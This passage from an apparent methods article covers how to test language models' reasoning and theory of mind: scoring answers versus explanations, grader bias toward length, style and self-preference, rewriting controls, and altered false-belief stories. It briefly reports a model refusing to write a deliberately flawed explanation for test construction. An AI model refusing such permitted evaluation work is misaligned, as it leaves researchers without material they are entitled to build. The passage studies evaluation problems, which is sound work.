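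The other two tasks used free-text answers, which markers scored without knowing that any came from a model. GPT-3 did relatively well on these, scoring 83% on the Strange Stories against 86% for people, and 62% against 46% on questions about the characters in a Hemingway story. On the four tasks scored from probabilities, it was significantly below people on three and level on the fourth only because of the indirect requests. Markers giving credit for fluent writing could explain this pattern, as could differences between the tasks. On the Hemingway story, people who matched GPT-3's perfect score for reading comprehension averaged 57% on the questions about characters, which suggests that much of its lead came from reading the story accurately.

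Probabilities are less useful for the models of 2026. Street and colleagues could not test Google's Gemini because its interface did not provide them, and Microsoft's documentation lists them as unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models. Even when probabilities are available, a model that normally writes a reasoning trace may favour one answer before reasoning and another afterwards, so probabilities measured before reasoning are a poor guide to the answer a user would receive. For such models, scoring a short written answer is usually better.

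### Explaining still affects the answer

Writing an explanation can still affect the answer when only the answer is scored. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of this effect. It introduces the Graduate Economic Reasoning Benchmark, which contains 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Each problem has four versions, covering every combination of with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without the closing sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, looked useful but did not change the correct answer.

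Thirty-eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7 Max, answered each version five times, producing 45,402 scored responses. xAI's Grok 4.3 judged whether the final answer was right and whether the response contained an explanation. When the prompt asked for an explanation, Grok also judged whether the reasoning matched the worked solution and whether the final answer followed from that reasoning, which Akimitsu calls coherence.

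| Version | Right answer | Explanation given | Correct reasoning | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no passage | 0.552 | 0.612 | – | – |
| No request, passage | 0.436 | 0.553 | – | – |
| Request, no passage | 0.622 | 0.932 | 0.579 | 0.859 |
| Request, passage | 0.491 | 0.924 | 0.459 | 0.846 |

Asking for an explanation raised the share of correct answers by 6.2 percentage points, and the passage lowered it by 12.3. A 6.2-point gain could easily distort a comparison in which only one group has to explain.

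Asking models to set out their steps did not detectably reduce the harm from the irrelevant passage. If it had helped them notice that the passage was irrelevant, the request would have helped more when the passage was present. The estimated interaction was −1.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the data are compatible with values from about −4 to +1. Explaining may have offset a point or so of the damage, but not much more. Models that reason by default were more accurate than the others, but the passage did not harm them detectably less.

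In the versions that did not request an explanation, 58.3% of responses contained one anyway. The request raised that share to 92.8%. Both sets of responses therefore included some with explanations and some without, so the 6-point gain probably understates the difference between explaining and not explaining. If the request worked only by adding explanations to responses that would otherwise have had none, the gain for those responses would be about 18 points (6.2 divided by 0.345). The real figure is probably lower, because the request may also have led models that would have explained anyway to work more carefully.

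Some models probably do much of their working in the explanation. On problems without the passage, asking for an explanation lengthened the output of the 17 models that reason by default by about 10%, but doubled that of the five models with no reasoning mode. Telling every respondent to give only the answer may therefore put models without a reasoning trace at a disadvantage. Since neither instruction is neutral, the safest course is to give everyone the same one, record which respondents explained anyway, and run the test both ways if the comparison matters.

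### When the form survives and the reasoning doesn't

The separate marks also show why a grader should not judge reasoning by its form. When models were asked for an explanation, the irrelevant passage cut the share of responses with correct reasoning from 0.579 to 0.459. Coherence fell only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.846, and models supplied an explanation almost as often as before. The typical failure was a complete derivation that led logically to a wrong answer.

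A combined score can hide much of this damage. Suppose a test gave one mark for a right answer and one for a coherent explanation. With the figures in the table, the average score would fall 7 points, from 74% to 67%, while the share of right answers fell 13 points. The average would fall less because the passage left the coherence of the explanations intact.

These results depend on a model judge, Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored a sample of the responses and agreed with Grok on 97.6% of the final answers. Akimitsu reports no such check for the reasoning or coherence scores. On another 7,434 responses, scored by a fixed rule instead of a judge, the passage lowered accuracy by 21 points, so the harm to accuracy doesn't depend on using a model judge.

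The mark for correct reasoning is less reliable because the judge had the verified answer, and the physics study described earlier found that judges with a key tend to infer errors in the reasoning from a wrong answer. Accuracy and correct reasoning fell by similar amounts, which Akimitsu interprets as a single failure of reasoning. It could also mean that the judge based the reasoning mark partly on the answer. The coherence mark stayed steady, which shows that the judge did not simply fail everything about a wrong answer, but the answer could still have influenced the reasoning mark.

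A missing explanation also counted as incorrect reasoning. GPT-5.5 often gave only an answer even when asked to explain, so it lost the reasoning mark regardless of the reasoning in its hidden trace. This lowers the reasoning scores but does not account for their fall, because among responses that did contain an explanation, the share with correct reasoning still dropped from about 62% to 50%.

### Asking for more than one right answer

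Answer-only tests can also guard against lucky guesses by including several questions about the same piece of understanding and giving credit only if every answer is right. Someone who guesses at five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right.

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to theory of mind. It contains 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee while the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. The model must give the breed Kailey would think the dog is, list everyone who knows the breed, and indicate whether each person knows it. Every answer depends on who was present when the group discussed the dog.

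GPT-4 did well on some question types when they were scored separately, getting about 90 out of 100 when asked whether each character knew a stated fact. But it got all the question types right in only 26.6% of cases, even with step-by-step prompting, compared with 87.5% for computer science students. Kim and colleagues call the isolated successes "illusory" theory of mind. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the students skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers thought redundant after the lists, so the models had more chances to make a mistake in each set. The result is also old, and de Haan and colleagues report that newer reasoning models do much better on this test.

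Requiring every answer to be right measures reliability as well as understanding. A respondent who understands the conversation but makes a careless mistake on one question in ten will get five out of five only 59% of the time. Testers should therefore publish the average accuracy as well.

Mondorf and colleagues report results on ConceptARC-100, a November 2026 set of 1,600 new puzzles built around the same 16 concepts as ConceptARC. Each puzzle gives three examples and ten new grids to solve. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.17%.

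If the model's errors had fallen at random across all the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It actually solved all ten far more often, so it had a reliable method for some puzzles and not for others. In the remaining 70%, it solved some grids and failed on others. It may have found a rule that worked only on certain grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. A one-grid test would have given it credit for many of these puzzles.

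The puzzles seem fair. Mondorf and colleagues checked each one by hand, and in 68.88% of them every grid was solved by at least one model. A very small model trained on 24 examples of each puzzle solved all ten grids in 58.3% of the puzzles, compared with 2% when trained on only three. But they tested no people and only models with publicly available weights, so the results don't show how human solvers or the strongest models would do.

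### What a right answer leaves open

Even ten right answers don't reveal how the respondent reached them. The original ConceptARC results showed that a model can find the right grid with a rule the test's designers never intended. Adding items exposes such a rule only if it gives a wrong answer on at least one of them. A rule that works on every test item may still fail elsewhere, so there is reason to alter the items as well as add more.

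Memorization poses a similar problem. The language models tested by Mondorf and colleagues averaged 54.39% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.18% on the new puzzles. We can't tell from the scores whether some of the models had seen the old puzzles in training or the new ones are harder. Street and colleagues left their stories out of their paper to keep later models from training on them, but this makes the stories harder for outsiders to examine.

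A wrong answer can also follow correct reasoning, as the ConceptARC image tasks showed. On a social cognition test, a respondent may track a character's beliefs correctly and then misread the question.

Sometimes an exam is meant to measure reasoning itself. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 29 raters of essays from the Thai bar exam. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, marked only whether the conclusion matched the official answer. Its average mark was 6.39, while the other raters' averages were between 4.6 and 5.1. In its comments, it consistently described a candidate's reasoning as wrong or incomplete, yet it awarded a 7, a mark meant for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. Lawyers have to persuade courts with arguments, so an examiner who ignores the argument isn't testing the skill the exam is meant to certify.

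## Separating what an explanation says from how it is worded

Some tests, such as bar exams, have to mark explanations. Several procedures help keep the wording from affecting the mark, though the more effective ones take more work.

### Separate scales

The simplest procedure is to have the grader mark content and wording separately, and to use only the content mark as the measure of understanding. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Polishing Every Facet of the GEM*, used separate scales in KoGEM, a test with 1,524 multiple-choice questions about Korean grammar. Models had to justify each choice in no more than 100 characters. Three native speakers rated explanations from three models that are now old. One scale was for factual accuracy, which the researchers call "faithfulness", though not in the sense of whether an explanation reports what produced the answer.

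| Model | Factual accuracy | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| HyperCLOVA HCX-003 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Claude and GPT-4o both had perfect scores for fluency and relevance but differed by 0.06 in factual accuracy. Averaging the four scales shrinks that gap to 0.02. Even the 0.06 gap is somewhat uncertain, because the raters agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

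Content and wording should be marked separately, because even an average designed to penalise low scores mixes the two. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to score responses from 0 to 4 for expressing a required concept, following the instruction and fluency. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. A response with 1 for the concept and 4 for the other two has an ordinary average of 3.0 but a harmonic mean of 2.0, so fluency can't make up for weak content. However, a response with 1 for fluency and 4 for the other two also gets 2.0. That is reasonable for the paper's aim of controlling a model's output without spoiling its quality, but in a test of understanding it would penalise the Sally-Anne respondent for clumsy wording.

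Separate scales for content and wording also rely on graders to keep the two judgements apart. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave six model reviewers a form with separate scores for soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, and an overall rating. The reviewers assessed 504 AI conference papers from 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had rewritten to sound more or less confident without changing the science. They strongly and consistently favoured confident wording. Rewrites that imitated native or non-native English had much smaller effects, which varied between reviewers. Including a separate clarity score evidently didn't stop wording from influencing the reviewers' verdicts.

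### A checklist, with the answer hidden

A checklist of required claims leaves less room for a general impression. For the Sally-Anne story it might contain three:

1. Sally left the marble in the basket.
2. She did not see Anne move it.
3. She therefore still believes it is where she left it.

The grader marks each claim as present or absent and copies the words that express it. The polished paragraph about sensible people contains none of the three claims. The clumsy explanation, "she dont know, she wasnt there when anne done it", contains the second and arguably implies the third. The tester should decide in advance how much a grader may infer, because requiring every step in full would again lower scores for weak expression.

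A checklist that only counts claims favours respondents who write down everything they can think of. Someone who says both that Sally was away and that she watched Anne move the marble would get credit for the first claim despite contradicting it with the second. The checklist needs an item for contradictions that undermine the argument. Graders also need a way to refer sound reasons the designer didn't foresee for review, or the checklist will penalise originality.

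Graders tend to trust the reasoning behind a right answer, so where possible they should see the story but not the respondent's final answer. Deleting the answer line is rarely enough, because most explanations repeat the answer. The tester can also blank out the repetition, so that the grader reads "she still thinks it is in ___". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which examines language bias in model judges, includes a useful check for this, which is to mark off the answer in each response and then see whether the remaining text gives it away.

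Rewording a two-sentence explanation of a false belief often changes what it says. The tester can then measure the confounding instead, by attaching the same explanation to a right answer and a wrong one and comparing the marks for content.

### Rewriting every explanation in one plain style

If graders respond to differences in wording, the tester can remove most of those differences by having a language model rewrite every explanation in the same plain style and showing graders only the rewrites. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) provides two sets of rewriting instructions, designed to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence in a peer review. Under the first, the model removes first-person phrasing, abbreviations, formal openers, emphatic adjectives, hedges and informal punctuation, and aims for 12 to 25 words per sentence. Under the second, it reduces each sentence to its core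 idea, stated as a fact in 12 to 18 words.

The first set is a good starting point for explanations, except for the rule against hedges. "Sally probably thinks it's in the basket" is a weaker claim than "Sally thinks it's in the basket", and a tester may care about the difference. The second set is riskier because a rewriter that looks for the core idea of a muddled explanation may produce a clearer idea than the respondent had.

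Careful rewriting turns the clumsy Sally-Anne explanation into "Sally does not know, because she was not there when Anne did it." The polished one becomes "Sally wants the marble. A sensible person looks where an object is. The marble is in the box, so Sally will look there," which makes its mistake easier to see. The rewriter should process every explanation, including those already plain, so that any side effects apply to all respondents.

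Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether rewording reasons changes how models judge them. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons. Each model then judged pairs of responses in which one answer was right and the other wrong. When a judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two words of its response with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it. Human raters compared 500 originals with their altered versions and found them equal in quality, so the judges had probably been reacting to familiar wording.

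Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competing response, so that both responses would be in the judge's own style. This made the judges more likely to prefer their own wrong answers. They explain this by suggesting that, without differences in style, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. That is plausible, although a paraphrase that weakened the competitor's reasons could have had the same effect. In either case, making the style uniform can't correct a judge that is mistaken about the question, so the judge still needs a checklist. The rewriter should also be a different model from the respondents and the judge.

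In another experiment, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons but kept the answers the same. The three stronger judges chose a competitor's correct answer more often when it came with a reason they had written themselves. Familiar reasons can therefore make judges favor correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Adjusting for length

A statistical adjustment leaves the explanations unchanged and corrects the scores. The best-known example dates from 2024 and concerns AlpacaEval, a chatbot test in which a GPT-4 judge compared a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The result was a win rate, which tended to be higher for models that wrote more. To correct this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a formula of this form:

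log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(D / SD) + instruction term

The model term is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. D is the difference in length between the two responses, SD is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

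The adjustment made the test much harder to manipulate. Before the adjustment, the baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The test's correlation with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

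However, as noted earlier, correcting scores for length can also remove differences in content. Suppose a grader gives one mark for each relevant claim and nothing for wording, and each claim takes 12 words. System C averages three claims per explanation (36 words, three marks) and system D averages two (24 words, two marks). Among explanations from the same system, each additional 12 words also bring one more mark. Adjusting the scores to equal length would eliminate C's lead, even though it came entirely from content.

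Dubois and colleagues found a related weakness when they tried to cheat their own test. They cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-adjusted rate was 25.9% because the formula attributed the harm done by the cuts to length. A penalty that kept the length effect small reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

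The adjustment also needs both short and long responses from every model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If one system always writes 80 words and another always writes 20, nobody can tell whether their scores differ because of length or understanding. The paper suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where those are missing.

Even with enough variety, comparing long and short responses can exaggerate the effect of length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. It found a much larger apparent effect of length when comparing existing long and short responses than when rewriting the same responses to change their length. It is therefore safer to estimate the effect by varying the length of an explanation while keeping its claims the same.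 For systems C and D, padding would not change the marks, so the tester would know that no correction was needed. The tester should repeat this for each new judge, since recent judges tend to penalise padding that older ones rewarded.

### Crossing content with wording

The strongest procedure varies content and wording independently. The tester prepares four versions of each explanation in a sample, and graders mark them without knowing which is which. Suppose the average marks out of ten are as follows:

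| Invented marks | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Flawed | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Polish is worth 1.2 marks to a sound explanation and 1.8 to a flawed one. Sound content is worth 2.5 marks when the wording is polished and 3.1 when it is plain. The effects are:

wording effect = (1.2 + 1.8) / 2 = 1.5

content effect = (2.5 + 3.1) / 2 = 2.8

interaction = 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6

The negative interaction means that polish raises the scores of flawed explanations more than those of sound ones, so this grader separates the two less well when both are polished. No single deduction for polish would therefore be fair. Taking 1.5 marks off every polished explanation would penalise the sound ones too much and the flawed ones too little.

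Suppose the same grader compares two systems. System A gives sound explanations 60% of the time and always writes polished prose, while System B gives sound explanations 75% of the time and always writes plainly. In their original wording, A's explanations average 0.60 × 8.6 + 0.40 × 6.1 = 7.60, and B's average 0.75 × 7.4 + 0.25 × 4.3 = 6.63.

| Wording | System A (60% sound) | System B (75% sound) |
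|---|---|---|
| As written | 7.60 | 6.63 |
| Both plain | 6.16 | 6.63 |
| Both polished | 7.60 | 7.98 |

System A scores almost a mark higher than the other system when their explanations are graded as written, but lower when both use the same style, whether polished or unpolished. Wording changes the result even though the grader gives content almost twice as much weight, because the systems differ by only 15 percentage points in soundness, while A's explanations are always polished and the other system's never are.

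RM-Bench, a test of reward models, uses a larger version of this design. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, each item has one right and one wrong response in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right response with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which are "easy" when the right response has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match and "hard" when the right response is plainer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a model relying on length or formatting will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. In the invented marks, sound explanations lead by 4.3 in the easy comparison and by only 1.3 in the hard one.

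*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when style interfered, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those models are now old and were not following a marking guide. The result is mainly a reason to report these hard comparisons separately, since an overall average could have hidden the failure.

### Making the flawed explanations

The flawed versions are the hardest to produce because each needs the right answer and an error that undermines the argument, and should match the sound version in length and tone. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) includes prompts that can serve as a starting point. Its "right for wrong reason" prompt instructs a model to give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation, in one concise paragraph, without hinting that anything is wrong. A second prompt has the same model judge whether its response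 combines a right answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning, and a yes counts as agreement between the two steps.

Across ten models, the steps agreed 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agreement was 100% for GPT-4o but only 47% for GPT-5. It was 90% when the first prompt was for a wrong answer with wrong reasoning, 83% for a right answer with correct reasoning, and 46% for a right answer with incomplete reasoning. Testers should therefore build flawed versions around a definite error, because models are inconsistent about when an explanation leaves out too much.

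These figures don't show how many of the explanations were flawed. A disagreement could mean that the model wrote a sound explanation by mistake, or that it wrote a flawed one and failed to notice the flaw. Agreement is ambiguous too, because "yes" was always the consistent reply, so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. They also found that models with higher self-consistency tended to repeat more of a set of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. A model's approval of its own work is therefore weak evidence that the work is right.

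It is better to have one model write the flawed explanations and a different model and a person check them. Sound explanations should be mixed in, so that a checker can't appear accurate by calling everything flawed. Testers should also record refusals, which affected 7.63% of attempts in Mancoridis and Hitzig's tests of reasoning. GPT-5.2, for example, refused to write a wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise. If refusals cluster in some topics, the remaining sample will not represent the whole test.

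The example in the "right for wrong reason" prompt is too obvious for this purpose, since it says that 2 + 2 is 4 and then argues that the sum is five. A tester will learn more by specifying a believable misconception, such as "Sally will look in the basket, because people usually search baskets before boxes." To keep the wording constant, the tester can use another technique from *Fairness or Fluency?*, which generates pairs of responses that are identical outside a marked passage. Here, the marked passage would contain the reason, with one version saying that Sally was away when Anne moved the marble and the other saying that people usually search baskets first.

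### How rewriting fails

Plain-style rewriting and the crossed design both require a rewriter that changes only the wording. A rewriter can fail by correcting errors in the content, making the content worse, or adding a style that the judge scores more highly.

| Failure | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | "She wasnt there" becomes "She was away, so she still believes it is in the basket" | Does the original support every claim in the rewrite? |
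| Damage | The rewrite leaves out the fact that Sally was away | Does the rewrite contain every claim in the original? |
| Favoured style | The "plain" version has the phrasing that the judge itself would use | Does the ranking hold with a different rewriter and with human graders? |

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a form of the second check on reworded test questions. One language model checked whether each rewrite still contained the information needed to answer correctly. A second model repeated the check, and the cases where the two disagreed determined the error bars. This is a good way to show uncertainty about the rewrites, but the check only detects lost information, so a rewrite that adds a step missing from the original would still pass.

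Measures of overall similarity are too coarse to replace these checks. "Sally saw Anne move the marble" and "Sally never saw Anne move the marble" share almost all their words but contradict each other. In the peer-review experiment, every kind of rewrite scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. But on AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, the less confident versions scored 0.895, against 0.965 for the more confident ones. Removing the words that expressed doubt or certainty raised the less confident versions' score to 0.935, so those words accounted for part of the shortfall.

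An example from Macharla Vasu and colleagues shows how a change of tone can alter a claim. The original sentence describes a method that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The less confident version uses "while seeking to preserve", which no longer implies that the method succeeds. The reviewers' preference for confident papers may therefore have been partly a reasonable response to stronger claims. The researchers had instructed the rewriter to preserve the strength of each claim, but it is difficult to change hedges without changing what a sentence asserts.

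Reber and colleagues developed a way to cancel some side effects of rewriting a text by rewriting it twice. In one test, they asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews started with a vowel, which should not affect their scores. One review began "It wsa great" and was full of typing errors. A reward model gave it −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great" but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites have the errors corrected, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

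A tester can do the same with explanations by making a polished one plain, polishing it again and comparing the two rewrites. The method is cheap, as Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 reviews twice for about $60. But it assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under study. Correcting spelling probably meets these conditions, but repairing an argument may not. A model might add more missing steps when polishing an explanation than when making it plain, and the tester would then mistake the effect of those steps for an effect of polish.

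The tester could be misled even if both rewrites repaired the explanation equally. In the invented marks, polish adds 1.8 marks to a flawed explanation. If the first rewrite corrected the flaw, both rewrites would be sound, and the tester would measure an effect of only 1.2 marks. Someone therefore still has to compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals, claim by claim.

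## Altering the story to test the understanding behind an answer

Testers can also change the question instead of the explanation. If they alter the Sally-Anne story so that the right answer changes, a respondent that has only learned the familiar answer will get the new version wrong, even if its explanation reads well.

| Kind of change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Sally "drops her marble into the basket and heads out" | Basket |
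| Reversal | The box is made of glass, and Sally looks around when she returns | Box |
| New story with the same structure | A clerk files a letter in one drawer, and a colleague moves it to another while she is at lunch | The first drawer |

A respondent who fails a paraphrase was relying at least partly on the original wording. Passing shows much less, because anyone who recognises the plot will pass too. A new story guards against memorised text, but a respondent can still answer correctly using the rule "people look where they left things", without considering what the character knows. A reversal reveals reliance on that rule by making it give the wrong answer. Failing a reversal is harder to interpret than failing a paraphrase, because the respondent may be following the old plot or may have missed a step that has little to do with minds, such as working out that people can see through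 glass.

A familiar explanation can still sound right after a change to the story reverses the correct answer. In the original story, "Sally didn't see Anne move the marble, so she still thinks it's in the basket" is sound reasoning. If the box is glass, the first half is still true but the conclusion is false. Two of the three claims in the previous section's checklist also remain true, so a grader who forgot to update it would give the explanation full marks even though its answer is wrong.

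### Early failures on small changes

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested the same model on slightly altered versions of two of Kosinski's stories. Like Kosinski, he compared the probabilities the model assigned to different endings of a sentence, so explanations did not affect the results.

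In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave 95% to chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

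In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 wrongly predicted that John would look for the cat in its old place when the containers were transparent, when the cat sat on top of them, and when Mark had phoned John about the move. It also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was still in the basket.

Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate when the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating", but an accidental extra space in his prompt had caused that result. Without the space, the model favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%.

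Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of his 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Ullman argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes, just as failing 213 × 261 would expose a machine that had only memorised a multiplication table. The analogy works only if the altered item requires nothing beyond the ability under test, and some of Ullman's items don't meet that condition. For example, when Sam can neither read the container's label nor see inside, she has no reason to believe it holds either popcorn or chocolate, so a test that offers only those two options has no right answer.

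Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, addressed the small sample by applying Ullman's changes much more widely, in a set of 183 questions based on 40 stories. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container instead of in it. The older text-davinci-002 did worse than GPT-4 on the originals but scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those last two changes, where the usual answer no longer applies.

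Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why models fail on altered stories. People rarely write about someone who looks for a thing and finds it where they expected, so models may learn to expect surprises. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to assume that every detail in a prompt matters, including a label that the character can't read.

*ExploreToM*, which Sclar and colleagues released in 2024, automated the search for difficult stories. It builds stories from simple actions, such as entering a room or moving an object, and looks for combinations that models get wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The program selected the stories for their difficulty, so these figures show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

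Ullman had declined to publish a generator of this kind because developers could train models on its output. In *OSCToM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) have since trained a small model on generated belief stories to improve its scores. A model trained this way may pass altered items because it has learned the alterations.

Newer models do better, but in de Haan and colleagues' 2026 study, the two stories that no model fully solved used two of Ullman's changes, the transparent containers and the object on top.

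### Marking beliefs instead of prose

Altered items can also test reasoning without anyone judging the wording of an explanation. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) started with seven scenarios, some about moved objects and others about mislabelled containers. They wrote up to ten altered versions of each and used a template to turn every version into 16 questions, 1,088 in total. The questions cover the true state of the world and the beliefs of characters who do and don't know the truth.

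The researchers also recorded what the main character should believe after each sentence, listing every possibility where the text allows more than one. Six open models answered each question directly, and then again after listing the character's belief sentence by sentence. The reasoning to be marked was therefore a list of short labels, with no prose that could raise or lower the score.

A program accepts a model's list if the entries match the annotated beliefs in order, the list leaves out nothing except repeats, and the last entry is the right belief. Suppose Sally puts the marble in the basket, Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble to a glass box, and Sally returns and looks around. Sally's annotated beliefs are basket, basket, basket, box.

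| Model's list | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| basket, basket, basket, box | Valid | Exact match |
| basket, box | Valid | Omits only repeats |
| basket, basket, box, box | Invalid | Sally learns of the move while she is away |
| basket, basket, basket, basket | Invalid | Follows the familiar plot to the wrong answer |

The rule sets strict requirements for content and none for style. But it allows omissions, so a shortened list can pass without showing when, according to the model, Sally's belief changed.

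Nickel and colleagues then asked whether the models' answers depended on these lists. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no measures, in this case whether the list was valid and whether the answer was right:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of responses with a valid list and a right answer, b the number with a valid list and a wrong answer, c the number with an invalid list and a right answer, and d the number with an invalid list and a wrong answer. If these counts are 40, 5, 20 and 35, φ is 0.53. The models' values ranged from 0.31 for Yi 34B to 0.58 for Llama 3 70B. Four of the six models reached 0.4, the researchers' threshold for calling a model faithful.

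That conclusion is too strong, because correlation does not prove that the list produced the answer. As with o3's puzzle rules, a hard item could cause errors in both the list and the answer. Some of the correlation also comes from the rule that a valid list must end with the right belief. On questions about that belief, a model with a valid list can answer wrongly only by contradicting its last entry. The correlation is better evidence that the answers agree with the stated reasoning than that the reasoning produced them.

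The researchers also looked for a placebo effect, their term for an accuracy gain from writing out beliefs even when the beliefs are wrong. They split the responses by whether the list of beliefs was valid and measured the gain in each group. Only Mixtral 8x7B improved substantially with invalid lists. Something about the format, such as the extra text before the answer, probably helped that model. A tester who saw only its higher accuracy might have attributed it to better reasoning.

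### Results by kind of change

The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on the false-belief questions.

| Change | Example | Direct answer | After listing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original story | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Transparent container | Esther can see the sweets in the bag | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Different preposition | The mangos are on the box, not in it | 32.9% | 24.2% |
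| Uninformative label | Charlie can't read | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| Character's own label or contents | Charlie filled the box himself | 45.9% | 50.4% |
| Another character's belief | The question is about Carl | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red | 55.7% | 43.6% |
| Unrelated information | Other objects stand nearby | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Past pattern | The bag always contains sweets | 50.8% | 51.9% |
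| Untrustworthy testimony | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Inference from preferences | The parents who chose the gift know what Esther likes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

Listing beliefs raised accuracy on the original stories by 22 points, but average accuracy across the ten kinds of change rose only from 47% to 48%. The models seem to have been good at writing out the familiar plot and much worse at revising it. Untrustworthy testimony was the main exception. Unrelated details only slightly reduced the accuracy of direct answers, unlike the irrelevant passages in the microeconomics experiment described earlier.

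Some scores are well below 50%, the level the researchers treat as guessing. A respondent who was merely confused should score near 50%, so 24% suggests a systematic tendency towards the wrong answer. The researchers' modest requirement for "robust" theory of mind was a score above 50% on all ten kinds, and no model met it.

Smaller differences in the table mean little. The percentages imply that each model answered at most 14 false-belief questions of each kind, and only eight about the uninformative label, so one answer could change a model's score by 7 to 12.5 points. With listed beliefs, Llama 3 70B scored 57% on transparent containers, with a 95% interval of 33% to 79%. Nickel and colleagues also didn't test people, who might find some of these stories difficult.

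The models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers left out models trained to produce a reasoning trace because they couldn't control the trace's structure. A tester could still ask a newer model to include a list of beliefs in its response. The list would be an explanation and might differ from the hidden trace, but a program could mark it by the same rule.

### Missing theory of mind or a missing inference?

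The main objection to altered items is that they often require extra inferences. To answer the transparent-bag question, a respondent must infer that Sam looks at the bag as well as the label, sees the popcorn and recognises it. Someone could understand beliefs and still miss one of these inferences.
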